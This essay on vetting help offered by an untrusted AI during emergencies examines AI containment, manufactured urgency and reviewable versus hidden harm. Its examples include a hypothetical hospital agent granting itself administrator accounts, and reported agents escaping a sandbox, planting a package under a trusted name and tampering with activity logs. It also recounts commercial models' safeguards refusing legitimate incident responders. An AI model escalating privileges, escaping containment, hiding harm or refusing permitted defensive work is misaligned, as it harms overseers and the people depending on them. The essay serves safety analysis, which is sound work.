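# Accepting Help from an Untrusted AI in an Emergency: Time Pressure, Vetting and Safeguards

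## What it means to vet help from an AI during an emergency

Vetting help means checking, before relying on it, where it came from, what it does, and whether someone independent agrees with it. Organisations routinely vet software, advice and plans, and they have established shortcuts for emergencies. Most of those shortcuts assume that the supplier wants the fix to work. That assumption is unsafe when the supplier is an AI system whose aims are in doubt, especially if the system is part of the emergency.

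A hypothetical case shows why it is hard to vet an AI's help in an emergency. Servers that run patient records and drug dispensing for a group of hospitals are crashing one after another. That morning, technical staff discovered that the AI agent that maintains the servers had been creating administrator accounts for itself without permission. They revoked the accounts and cut the agent off from the network, except for one text channel. The agent now sends about 300 lines of code through that channel and says the code will stop the crashes. It also says that staff must install the code within the hour, before the fault reaches the backups.

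The staff used containment that morning, which means they limited what the AI could reach or affect while people decided what to do about it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) warns that containment can come too late if the system has already gained control of significant resources. The agent may be a hostile AI, one whose aims conflict with those of the people responding to it. It may also have malfunctioned and made the accounts for some innocent reason. The staff cannot tell which, so to them it is an untrusted AI, and they cannot accept its help just because it says the help is sound. Assistance here means anything it supplies for them to use.

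### Threat, surprise and a short time to decide

The hospitals are in a crisis by the definition most later writers use, which comes from political scientist Charles Hermann's *International Crisis as a Situational Variable* (1969). Under that definition, a crisis threatens decision-makers' most important goals, takes them by surprise, and leaves them little time to decide before the situation changes and they face a different choice.

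This definition depends less on how much time there is than on what changes when it runs out. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American leaders had about a week to decide on a blockade. Hermann still counts that as short, because removing the missiles would have become far more dangerous once they were ready to fire. The AI's "within the hour" is therefore a factual claim that something will happen at the end of the hour that staff cannot put right afterwards. *Emergencies*, a page in Google's public guide to reviewing code, makes the same distinction. It calls a deadline hard if missing it would be disastrous, and treats most deadlines as soft. An adversary can also invent, cause or exaggerate a deadline so that people skip their checks, which is known as manufactured urgency.

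Emergencies sometimes leave only hours to act, though even afterwards people disagree about how strict the deadline was. In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, the programming language behind a large share of websites, released fixes for two critical flaws nicknamed PHP2Shell. *PHP2Shell*, an account by Fastly, a company that filters web traffic, reports that tools named after the flaws were scanning the internet more than nine hours before the scheduled release. Nobody could have known on the morning of the release how serious the attacks would be. Three weeks later there had been millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*, and some experts had come to think the threat overblown.

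Hermann also expected the most senior people, who have the rank to ignore the usual procedures, to make the decisions in a crisis. He expected them to have little new information and so to rely on analogies with past events, or on what they already believed about whether the source of the trouble is friendly. A hospital director who has had two good years from the agent will look at those 300 lines differently from one who never liked it. When there was no surprise, Hermann expected officials to have a plan ready and to act on it almost by reflex, faster than in a crisis. His example is Berlin in 1948, where the American commander had proposed an airlift more than two months before the Soviets stopped traffic to the city. These were hypotheses with illustrations. Some support came much later, when Margaret Hermann and Dayton (2014) examined 81 cases in *Transboundary Crises through the Eyes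 of Policymakers* and found that the urgency and surprise policymakers perceived helped to shape how they decided.

### Four kinds of assistance

The AI's warning about the backups is information, which staff can check if it points to something they can look at, such as a log file. They can hardly check it if it concerns something they can't see, such as copies of the agent running elsewhere. Checking also takes time, even when nobody suspects the AI of anything. In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) took a group of experts through an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan and offered them a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military actions. The experts immediately wanted to know more about the system, and why it recommended what it did, before they would give it any confidence. People can drop a false belief more easily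 than they can reverse what they did because of it. The same exercise included a fake video of Taiwan's president under arrest, and the organisers concluded that proof of the forgery might come too late to calm the public.

Software is easier to examine, since staff can read the code, run it on a spare machine and show it to an outsider. But even careful reading can leave flaws in place. heise online's *PHP security check uncovers critical vulnerabilities* reports that specialists spent almost two months auditing the PHP interpreter before a release in November 2024 and found 27 vulnerabilities. The two flaws of October 2026, which affected versions much older than the audit, remained after it. Staff can also undo an installation, but only in part. The *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* from NIST, the US standards agency, lists uninstalling the patch (a small fix to existing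 software), returning to the previous version and restoring from backup. None of these reverses what the code did while it ran, such as copying a password and sending it elsewhere.

The AI might provide a plan or design, such as an order for restarting the hospitals' systems or a layout for a safer network. People can read all of it before acting on any of it, and they can stop halfway. They cannot easily check whether it is good, because that depends on predictions and on alternatives the AI may have left out. It also becomes harder to undo with each step they carry out.

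With direct action, staff let the AI into the servers to do the repair itself. There is nothing to inspect beforehand except a promise, so the checking consists of watching, and then of looking at what changed. Some of the changes will be reversible and some not. Direct action also requires the staff to loosen containment, which none of the other kinds does openly. I say "openly" of the

 others because code that runs with administrator rights is direct action at one remove: whoever installs the 300 lines lets the AI's instructions back onto the servers.

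### The ordinary steps, and how long they take

Vetting software normally starts with its source. NIST tells organisations to confirm that a patch is authentic and intact before they test or install it, since it may come from a rogue supplier or have been tampered with on the way. Software can do this in seconds by comparing digital signatures. In the hospital case, the code passes this check, but that doesn't help the hospital decide whether to trust it, because everyone already knows where the code came from.

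The next step is a test in isolation, on machines that cannot affect live systems. This takes hours if the tests already exist and longer if someone has to write them. OVHcloud, the hosting company behind *php2shell*, had to protect more than 6 million websites on about 5,000 servers during the October emergency. It compiled each PHP version, ran the PHP project's own test suites on the relevant parts, and added new tests to confirm that whatever worked before still worked.

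Then someone who did not write the fix reads it. This step varies in length more than any other, from perhaps an hour for a short patch to two months for the PHP audit. A review can be worth doing even after good tests, as when OVHcloud's reviewers found two defects that the test suites had missed.

The fix then goes to a few machines, which NIST calls canaries, before it goes to the rest. For a large routine update, NIST describes a first round of a few days with technical staff and a second of a few weeks with volunteers. In an emergency, the canary period shrinks to between a few minutes and a few hours. Using canaries is a simple form of staged adoption, which means using help first where failure is small and reversible, then more widely as results come in. OVHcloud did something similar with a firewall rule against the attack. At first the rule only flagged suspicious requests, because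 blocking them could have broken sites that used the same feature legitimately.

Checking after a fix has no natural end point. Staff confirm that the fix is in place and took effect, then watch for changes in how the software behaves, which NIST recommends partly in case the patch itself was malicious. ITPro reports that for many teams in October this was the hardest part, because version numbers were unreliable and outside scans gave both false positives and false negatives. An intruder who got in before the fix may also still be there. ABA Banking Journal's *With AI threats, CISA offers agencies guidelines for patching software vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes CISA, the US cyber defence agency: "Applying a patch generally does not evict a threat actor."

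Under time pressure, teams cut waiting first. In the standard procedure that Micro Focus' *Emergency Change (process ST 2.4)* describes, a special board approves the change without waiting for the regular meeting, and staff may shorten testing or, in extreme cases, skip it. Google tells reviewers in an emergency to focus on speed and whether the code resolves the emergency, and to review it thoroughly later. But such follow-up is unreliable. Infosecurity Magazine's opinion piece *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* argues that many teams closed their October incidents too early, while stolen passwords and keys were still valid. The checks most likely to remain in an emergency are therefore the quick ones, which establish who sent the code and whether it stops the crashes.

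The ordinary timetable for fixing flaws is also getting shorter. In June 2026 CISA gave US civilian agencies three days to deal with the most dangerous flaws, down from an average of two to three weeks, partly because attackers now use AI to find and exploit them. Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that only 1% of the flaws at one agency fell into that class, and that a former CISA official doubted whether so many agencies could keep up. Agencies may also disable the system or take it off the internet instead of installing a fix, according to CNA's *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*. The hospitals could likewise shut down the database and dispense drugs from paper charts for a day, which would be slow and somewhat dangerous but would not depend on the AI's honesty.

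### Three ways help can be bad

The AI may simply be mistaken. Its patch might stop the crashes but corrupt some records, much as one of the defects at OVHcloud could have garbled certain data in visitors' sessions. Overreliance means following wrong advice when one's own judgement or a check would have done better. Ordinary vetting suits this fault well because the mistake isn't deliberately hidden, so a test that resembles real use has a fair chance of revealing it.

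Help can also be sound and still serve the AI's ends. Suppose a patch works perfectly but needs a permanent connection to the agent for later updates. A search for errors in the code would find none, but the staff would give up part of their containment of the agent by installing it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a report on loss of control for the research group Apollo Research, warn that future systems could manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more access and permissions. A milder version of the problem needs no hostile intent. Chivvis and Kavanagh point out that an assistant built by a defence ministry might recommend different actions from one built elsewhere. Staff can check for both problems by asking what the AI gains if they accept its help, and whether another fix would work without that gain.

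The help may also contain hidden harm. On the day of the PHP release, someone published a malicious version of LiteLLM, a tool that programmers use to connect to AI models, through two widely used distribution sites. Infosecurity Magazine reports that it ran every time the programming language Python started and collected passwords, access keys and cloud credentials. Hidden code can also stay inactive until it reaches a live network or a certain date, in which case a test on a spare machine shows nothing. The harmful part doesn't have to look like an attack, either. Fastly notes that the PHP flaws offered no telltale text to search for, because the exploit worked by making a request fail at exactly the wrong moment. A hostile AI could plant a similar weakness, and a reviewer who found it might well mistake it for an accidental bug.

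Suppose an AI offers 100 fixes in such circumstances, of which 60 are good, 20 are mistaken, 10 are sound but self-serving, and 10 are secretly harmful. Suppose also that a quick test catches 16 of the mistaken fixes, one of the harmful ones and none of the self-serving ones, so 83 pass. The share of mistaken fixes falls from 20% to about 5%, while the combined share of self-serving and harmful ones rises from 20% to about 23%. The test gives staff good reason to feel safer about errors, but not about the AI's aims.

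The hospitals can better guard against hidden harm by using the AI's diagnosis but discarding its code and having their own engineers write the fix. The engineers then need to verify only the diagnosis, rather than trust 300 lines of the AI's code. This will probably take them more than an hour.

Responders in this position can follow one of three policies. They can refuse all help from the AI and accept the consequences. They can use its help at once and check it afterwards. Or they can accept help only under a precommitted rule, one they set before the crisis and made hard to waive during it. A review period, for example, requires that a minimum time pass and stated checks be done before anyone uses what the AI has offered.

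## The case for refusing all help from a hostile AI, and what refusal costs

Under a policy of total refusal, the hospital staff close the text channel, or leave its messages unread, and repair the servers without the agent's help. Much of the case for this policy comes from the philosophers David Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), and Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014). Both were writing about how to contain machines far more intelligent than people, and neither proposed a rule for emergencies. The argument has four premises: everything the AI supplies is a means of influence; an adversary more capable than the reviewers can hide harm that they will miss; tired staff can follow a flat ban without having to make judgements; and bargaining rewards the AI for creating the crisis. If all four hold, every accepted fix carries a risk that staff cannot measure,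 and accepting it makes the next crisis more likely.

### Testing the premises

Chalmers discussed keeping an AI inside a simulated world from which nothing could leak. He concluded that a perfect seal is impossible, or at least pointless, because a system has to affect people to be useful to them, and even watching it lets some information out. Accepting the agent's help would therefore expose the hospital staff to its influence. Bostrom thought people were the weak part of any such container, and that a sufficiently manipulative AI might need very few words to influence them. The warning about the backups has probably already changed what the staff are thinking about, whether or not they believe it.

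That premise is true, but the amount of influence varies greatly. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, and ten such answers can pick out one of 1,024 possible messages. The agent's 300 lines of code, at 40 characters a line and eight bits a character, come to 96,000 bits. If the staff write down beforehand what they will do on a "yes" and on a "no", and both actions are acceptable, a one-word reply lets the agent choose only between those two. This protection disappears if either action would be a disaster. It also weakens as the conversation goes on, so Bostrom advised asking few questions and keeping the answers short.

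Chalmers's point is also a problem for those who would refuse all help. If nobody will ever use anything the agent produces, there is little reason to keep it running, so refusal leads naturally to switching it off, though not necessarily to destroying it. After its own models attacked another company in July 2026, OpenAI stopped running the model mainly responsible and moved the saved copies into restricted storage. Investigators can still question a stored model months later, in calmer conditions. Refusal may therefore only delay getting information that keeps its value, but when servers are crashing now, the delay itself does harm.

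The same incident offers some support for the premise about hidden harm. OpenAI was testing how well two models could exploit software flaws. Agents running on them broke out of their sandbox, an isolated test environment, and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they looked for the answers to the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents found at least three previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, the program that supplied the sandbox with software. They used one to store their own software package under the name of a trusted one. Any machine that requested the trusted package would have received theirs instead, although OpenAI found no sign that this happened. An AI that can find flaws a product's developers missed can presumably also write flaws that reviewers will miss.

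Reviewers can vet help from an AI that programs better than they do. They can insist on help in a form they know how to check, throw away whatever they don't understand, and use another AI to look for flaws. The argument that they can't vet the help is strongest where they must take it exactly as it comes, as with a long patch that only the AI can explain.

A flat ban is most attractive when people are tired. Hugging Face's staff worked around the clock to respond when attackers spread through its systems over a weekend. Even an exhausted engineer can follow the rule "Install nothing from the agent." But somebody has to decide which AIs the rule covers. The hospital staff do not know whether their agent is hostile or merely faulty, so in practice a ban on hostile AI becomes a ban on every AI they have begun to doubt.

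The ban is also hard to apply once people have read the offer. Suppose the hospital's engineers have nearly finished their own patch when the agent sends them the same one. If they abandon the patch because the agent proposed it, the agent can block any repair by suggesting it first. If they carry on, they must judge whether they would have used the patch without the agent's message, which is the sort of judgement the ban was meant to spare them. The rule therefore works best when the repair team never sees the messages, either because someone has closed the channel or because a person outside the team reads them instead.

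The bargaining premise is about the AI's incentives. Suppose the AI loses 2 units of whatever it values by causing a crisis, because people will contain it more tightly afterwards, and gains 10 units if they accept its terms. If they accept with probability p, the AI gains on average from causing a crisis when 10p is greater than 2, or when they accept more than one time in five. Responders who always refuse remove this motive, provided the AI knows they will refuse.

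The staff can also remove this incentive by cutting what the AI gains. If they read the agent's diagnosis but grant it no access, make it no promises and don't relax containment, its gain might fall from 10 units to 1. Causing the crisis would then not be worthwhile for the AI, even if the staff used its diagnosis every time. So this premise supports a ban on rewarding the AI for help more than a ban on using its help. The premise also doesn't apply when the AI caused the trouble for some other reason. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so to get answers to a test, and no policy on accepting help would have deterred them.

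### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Bostrom himself saw a use for an AI that nobody trusts. When an answer is hard to find but easy to check, it matters much less who supplied it. Finding the two factors of 8,051 by hand takes most people a few minutes, but confirming that 83 times 97 makes 8,051 takes a few seconds, even if a known liar offered the numbers. Bostrom's main example is mathematical proof. Discovering a proof may take more insight than any human has, but a simple program can check each step if the proof is written out in full.

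Computer scientists have a precise version of this idea. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every true "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The definition doesn't require similar evidence for a "no". Responders face the same asymmetry, because they can check the agent's claim that a copy of it is on a particular server by looking there, but to check a claim that there are no other copies, they would have to search everywhere a copy could be.

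OpenAI had trouble with that search even though it owned the models and the computers. By 23 July its staff reported that they had shut down everything running on the family of models involved. On 29 July they found one more version in use and shut it down too.

The Hugging Face intrusion also provides a nearly ideal example of a checkable answer. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a company blog's summary of Hugging Face's own technical report, explains that the agents scrambled their traffic with a secret key. A simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators found after reproducing the key. If a captured agent had offered the key, an engineer could have tested it almost at once by checking whether it turned the scrambled traffic into readable commands. A successful test would not have ruled out other keys.

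Even a true answer can mislead by what it leaves out. An agent with three copies could reveal two of them, and staff who found both where it said might well stop looking. They also need to check carefully, since opening a file to confirm that it exists could run whatever is inside.

With software, staff can confirm fairly quickly that the crashes stop, but it is much harder to confirm that the code does nothing else. Suppose the 300 lines misbehave only when they receive one particular 64-bit number. A machine testing a million numbers a second would need more than 500,000 years to try all of the roughly 18 billion billion possibilities. A machine-checked proof can cover every input at once, but it proves only the statement someone wrote down. The hospitals would have to specify exactly what "nothing else" means for a live database, and they could not let the agent write that specification.

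Checking an answer can be easier than finding it, but this advantage is much smaller for plans. Staff can verify that a restart order respects the known dependencies between systems, but not that the restart will succeed. The advantage is smallest when the agent acts directly, which is another reason to ask it only where the fault is and leave the repair to the engineers.

When checking every answer would take too much work, Bostrom suggests checking a random sample. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 20 of them false, and staff check ten at random. The chance that all ten are true is just under one in ten, so a sample with no false answers is decent evidence that there are not many lies. But Bostrom points out that this works only for questions that staff are able to check. An AI that can tell which answers staff can't check can lie only on those.

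### What responders give up by refusing

The AI may be the only source of information on where its copies are, what it has damaged and which weaknesses it used. Responders who refuse its help can often make up for this by assuming that anything it could have reached is compromised, and replacing it all. According to SANS, a cybersecurity training institute, Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because AI agents had left fragments of test code across its systems, and responders could not tell these from real rootkits, the programs that intruders use to keep hidden access. The company also began replacing many more passwords and keys than the ones it knew the agents had taken.

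An honest list of what the agents had installed might have saved some of that work. But the list would also have had to be complete, and these agents would have been unreliable sources. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* reports that METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found that at least a fifth of the agents showed an interest in tampering with the records of their own activity. Even with the list, a careful team would probably have rebuilt most of the same machines. Refusing to hear about the damage is therefore less of a loss than it first appears, provided the responders are able to rebuild.

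Information about weaknesses is harder to replace. OpenAI took its compromised copy of Artifactory offline on 5 July, blocked the routes it knew about and restarted its security tests on 7 July. By the next day the agents were getting out through a flaw OpenAI did not know about. After the attack on Hugging Face came to light, OpenAI removed Artifactory from that research environment, which solved the problem without a list of its flaws, but hospitals cannot so easily remove the system that holds their patient records.

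Refusing all help loses the most when the AI has hidden copies of itself. Responders can rebuild their own network without its help, but they cannot rebuild everyone else's, and a copy outside their control may keep acting while they work. By refusing, they give up anything the AI might tell them about where a copy is, even though such a claim is one of the easiest to check.

Refusal can also prolong the outage. If the hospital's engineers would need three hours to confirm the agent's diagnosis and write their own patch, but twelve to find and fix the fault unaided, refusal means nine more hours of paper charts and manual dispensing. Whether that delay is too long depends on how likely the help is to be harmful and how bad the harm would be. A later section covers this calculation.

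### How Hugging Face lost its usual AI tools in July 2026

A team that refuses the hostile AI can still use other AI systems, and may badly need to. Players in one crisis exercise unplugged every AI they had, and lost. At Hugging Face, a monitoring system that used language models to sort security alerts flagged the break-in. By then the intruders had taken some 17,600 recorded actions, most of them failed attempts that hid the successful ones. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company's judgement that reconstructing the actions by hand was impractical.

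The security team first tried leading commercial models, which run on their providers' computers. Analysing the logs meant submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". It does not name the models, but James (2026), in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, identifies them as Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, made by the Chinese company Z.ai. Hugging Face ran it on its own machines, so the attack data, including stolen passwords, did not go to an outside company. The team used the model to unscramble the agents' traffic, rebuild the timeline and work out which credentials the agents had touched.

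The company has said that AI let it do in hours what would usually take days. That compares working with AI to working without it, and the disclosure does not include a figure for how long the refusals delayed the team. The dates put a rough upper limit on the delay. Hugging Face detected the intrusion in the week of Monday 13 July, the day of the agents' last recorded action, and published its findings on 16 July. The blocked requests, the change of model and the first analysis must therefore have fitted into about three days, and the delay itself was probably much shorter.

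It is also unclear whether the delay helped the attackers. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) concluded that effective defence would have been impossible without the switch. A senior Hugging Face staff member said that GLM-5.2 helped contain the attack very quickly. But the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by ChinaTalk, read the main investigations closely and saw no evidence that open models provided much defence during the attack. The tasks that Hugging Face describes in detail are mostly investigation, which fits Patel's reading. Clem Delangue, the company's chief executive, told Fortune that responders cannot have tools refusing to examine malicious code during an active incident. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model to battle* (Forlini, 2026) notes that Delangue's business depends on open models,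 but his argument is still reasonable because a stolen password stays dangerous until someone discovers the theft.

Hugging Face had lost a trusted helper rather than refused a hostile one, and none of the published accounts mentions an offer of help from the attacking agents. The episode is therefore evidence about the disadvantages of lacking good tools in an emergency, and only indirectly about those of refusing an adversary's help.

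The incident does show how a flat ban can go wrong, since the providers were applying something close to one. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent shows cost of US* explains that attackers had previously tricked models by posing as defenders, which made AI companies wary of relaxing their safeguards. The Stack quotes a statement Anthropic made two weeks before the break-in, saying it had deliberately set its filters to block some requests it knew were probably harmless. Such a rule is easy to apply because nobody has to judge who is asking, but it also blocks honest people who look just like dishonest ones. A hospital that bans help from every doubtful AI will likewise turn away an agent that was only malfunctioning. OpenAI later dealt with the problem for one customer, Hugging Face, by admitting it to a programme for trusted users.

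Hugging Face lost little quality by falling back on GLM-5.2, because it was close to the leading models of a few months earlier. Other responders may lose more. DeGrazia, who investigates computer break-ins, writes in *When Frontier Models Say No* that the big commercial models are usually the best available, while local ones offer privacy and freedom from restrictions. Hugging Face advises responders to prepare before an incident by choosing and vetting a model that can run in-house. That is easier for a company whose business is hosting AI models than for a group of hospitals, which might need to arrange it through a supplier.

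A replacement should also have no connection to the suspected AI, but responders may not know enough to be sure of that. When Hugging Face published its disclosure, it did not know which model had attacked it. Two models were involved, one of which was GPT-5.6 Sol running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI was selling the standard version of that model at the time, so a team in the same position could have unknowingly used it to analyze the logs.

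## The case for using offered help before it has been fully checked

Under this policy, the hospital staff install the agent's 300 lines now and read them afterwards. Hardly anyone would defend doing this with an AI they knew to be hostile, but the reasoning behind it is common among emergency professionals. Michael Ryan, then head of emergencies at the World Health Organization, told reporters in March 2020, as Covid-19 was spreading, that "speed trumps perfection." Ryan had worked on Ebola outbreaks and thought the worst mistake was to do nothing for fear of being wrong.

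Supporters of the policy point out that choosing to wait can also hurt people. Suppose checking the patch keeps the hospitals on paper charts for nine more hours, during which they give 5,000 doses of medicine. If paper charts cause one extra serious error in every 2,500 doses, two patients are harmed while staff test a fix that may have been good. An inquiry would trace a bad patch to whoever installed it, but would probably never connect those two errors with whoever asked for more testing.

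They also argue that checking never ends in certainty. If each day of review finds half of the remaining faults, about 3% are left after five days and some will always remain, so every team stops before it has found them all. That is true, but on the same figures the first day finds as many faults as all the later days together, so the argument supports a short review better than no review. The argument is stronger when the concern is hidden harm, which another day of reading may well miss. The staff would then have to decide whether to trust the supplier at all, because the code is not safe to install just because more reading would not help.

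### How fire commanders decide

The best evidence for acting quickly comes from the psychologist Gary Klein's studies of firefighters. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1986), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed experienced commanders about 32 unusually difficult incidents. The commanders hadn't compared options at roughly four-fifths of the 156 decision points the researchers identified, although the researchers had expected them to weigh two at a time.

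Klein called what they did recognition-primed decision-making. A commander first recognises the fire as a familiar type. This recognition gives the commander a sense of which details matter, what should happen next, what is achievable, and what one normally does. The commander then imagines carrying out that usual response in this particular building. If nothing goes wrong, the crew does it. If something does, the commander adjusts the plan, or drops it and considers the next most typical response. The commander chooses the first plan that seems good enough, even if a better one exists.

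The commander also keeps comparing events with expectations. In Klein's best-known case, a lieutenant led a crew into a house to put out what looked like a small kitchen fire. Water had little effect on it, and the living room was too hot and too quiet for a fire of that kind. The lieutenant ordered everyone out without knowing why, and the floor collapsed soon afterwards. The main fire had been in the basement.

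These were recollections, and they are better evidence of how commanders choose than of whether slower thinking would have led to better choices. Klein and other colleagues addressed that question in 1995 by asking chess players to think aloud about unfamiliar positions. The first move the players considered was usually much better than a move picked at random.

Klein's model fits the hospital case badly in one respect. A commander's first option comes from memory, where years of fighting fires have already eliminated many bad ideas, but the agent's code comes from outside. Imagining what happens after they install the code won't help the staff much either, because a patch with a hidden purpose would also stop the crashes.

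### When experience deserves trust

Klein spent several years working through these questions with Daniel Kahneman, who was known for research on the errors of intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that quick judgements deserve trust on two conditions. The setting must be regular enough that visible signs predict what will happen, and the person must have had enough opportunity to learn those signs from prompt, clear feedback. Firefighting and nursing often meet both conditions, while long-range political forecasting doesn't. A person's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold.

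Bad feedback can teach people the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients would develop typhoid. The physician examined their tongues by hand without washing between patients, which infected them and made the predictions come true.

People can develop good intuition even against an opponent who lies. Kahneman and Klein count poker and warfare as settings that people can learn, since some moves reliably improve the odds even though the outcome stays uncertain. But poker players learn by playing thousands of hands and seeing many of the cards afterwards. In a first encounter with a hostile AI, nobody on the staff has ever found out whether an offer like this one was honest, and they may not find out this time either. If hidden code stays inactive for six months, a disastrous decision to accept help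 will look like a good one until then, and the staff will trust the next offer more. The AI also controls many of the signs they judge by, such as how tidy the code is and how candid its explanation sounds.

So a first encounter doesn't meet the conditions when it comes to the AI's motives, but it may well meet them for other parts of the problem. An engineer who has seen hundreds of server failures and thinks this one looks like a full disk should probably act on that at once. The same engineer's sense that the agent means well deserves little weight, though it may feel just as certain.

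### PHP2Shell and the price of waiting

Software patching is a good field for comparing speed with caution because thousands of organisations face the same choice on the same day. The emergency over the PHP2Shell flaws in October 2026 is the largest recent example. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether it was a real emergency or an overreaction. The answer differs for each delay involved.

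The longest delay was within the PHP project itself. According to @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？*, a developer noticed signs of one of the flaws in 2024, while fixing problems from that year's audit. If PHP ran out of memory while preparing a request, it could later treat the half-prepared data as valid. Nobody had shown how to exploit this. Every proposed fix risked breaking existing programs or causing other problems, and the security team, which worked by consensus, couldn't agree on one. The PHP Foundation, which funds much of the language's development, has since called the delay a structural failure.

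That changed on 11 August 2026, when a researcher at the security company Calif, which was auditing PHP, showed that the flaw let an outsider run code on a server. OpenAI reported the same cause that day, and another company, Wiz, found a further route two weeks later. AI models helped with the discoveries. Richter (2026), in *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites*, names GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the July attack on Hugging Face. PHP's maintainers didn't need to trust any model to use such a finding, because they could run the demonstration to see whether it worked. They had plenty of practice at checking reports, having dealt with more than 100 since July that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

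The fixes were less rushed than their release. PHP had made them its top priority for ten weeks, and Linux distributors received them in advance. The notices in PHP's *News Archive* (2026) do not describe how the team tested them. Root.cz's *PHP chce vylepšit bezpečnostní politiku a nasadí více odborníků, auditorů i nástrojů* describes the team's general methods, which include special builds that expose memory errors and environments for reproducing faults on the platforms PHP supports. AI tools help to find and confirm problems, and people decide on the repairs. The team had time and suitable tools, but the length of time it spent testing the fixes is not public.

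The emergency began when information about the flaws leaked. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) reports that identification numbers for the flaws began to circulate online on the afternoon of 20 October, and that PHP brought its release forward by a day, to 14:00 UTC on the 21st. Calif then accidentally published a video of the attack working. At 07:41 on the 21st, the security company Chainguard released corrected software to its own users, more than six hours before the agreed time. This early release protected Chainguard's users but put others at greater risk, because attackers could now compare the old and new versions and work out what had changed while most of the world still had no fix to install.

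Website operators had to stay online unprotected, go offline, or install the fix as soon as it came out. Many went offline. The Indian Express' *What is PHP2Shell* (2026) lists services run by Japan's finance ministry, the Port of Rotterdam and the Wikimedia Foundation among them. Japan's computer emergency centre told organisations to update promptly, but only after adequate testing. Nobody knew how soon working attacks would arrive, and how much testing was adequate depended on that.

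Lupa.cz's *PHP2Shell očima CTO Webglobe* gives an inside account of how the hosting company Webglobe updated the supported versions of PHP on 1,200 servers in about three hours. The oldest versions took until the end of the next day, and Webglobe had to write its own fixes for some of them. For one old version, the team temporarily left out a less-used extension to save time.

With hindsight, most operators had time for a day of testing. The count of millions of attempted attacks probably overstated the danger, since Webglobe found that the thousands of requests reaching its servers were mainly scans for unpatched machines. PHP's security team examined the attack samples circulating just after the release and found none that worked. The first confirmed break-ins, on 24 October, were into decoy servers. One likely reason working attacks were slow to appear, according to TechRadar's *Experts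 reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*, is a standard defence that shuffles a program's location in memory so that attackers can't predict it.

Waiting for weeks, however, was risky. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports attacks from 30 October on security equipment made by Check Point, in which intruders installed backdoors and destructive tools. Intruders also used the flaws to get into a network affiliated with the US government. In Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026), figures from the search company Censys show that more than half of the 50 million exposed servers still lacked the fix in mid-November.

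PHP had to follow the October fix with another on 19 November, for a flaw nicknamed phpAfterShell. If an attacker interrupts PHP while it is saving a visitor's session, the file can end up mixing old and new data, which PHP may later turn into running code. Root.cz reports in *PHP opravuje sedm kritických chyb, phpAfterShell obchází říjnovou záplatu* that the flaw gets round the October fix, whereas The Blaze reports in *A huge vulnerability has put most of the internet's websites open* (2026) that the October fix worked and this is a separate hole. The difference matters little to website operators, who needed to update again within a month either way.

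### Log4j and the price of haste

In the Log4j emergency of December 2021, the fix itself was rushed. Log4j is a free component that many Java programs use to record what they do. A short piece of text in those records could make it fetch code from another computer and run it, so an attacker might only have to type that text into a login form. The Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j, released its first fix, version 2.15.0, as the news became public around 10 December.

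That version stopped the attack in the usual setup but left some less common setups vulnerable. Apache first rated the remaining hole at 3.7 out of 10, as a way to crash a program, and within days raised the rating to 9.0 because attackers could use it to run code. Version 2.16.0 came out on 13 December and switched off the dangerous feature by default. A few days later, version 2.17.0 fixed another way to crash programs, and at the end of the month, 2.17.1 fixed another, much narrower way to run code.

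Installing Log4j 2.15.0 at once was still sensible for almost everyone. It blocked the attack that criminals were using, and a team that waited for the last of the four versions would have been exposed for over two weeks. The haste harmed those who installed the first version and ignored the later ones. Others only had to repeat the work. Staff at one US government department worked 33,000 hours on Log4j, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's 2022 report.

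Both cases favour a quick fix with later corrections over a long wait for a perfect one. This approach worked with Apache because its mistakes were honest, outsiders could find them in the code and report them, and Apache welcomed the reports. Acting quickly can cause harm even when the supplier is honest and responsive, as when a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed millions of Windows computers in 2024, but such a supplier then helps to repair the damage.

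### Friendly suppliers and temporary blocks

A hostile AI offers none of this, which is the main objection to using patching as a model. Confirming a fix's source is reassuring when the source is PHP, which has a long record and no reason to attack its users, but not when the source is the agent. If the agent's first patch proves flawed, the staff would be unwise to install its second.

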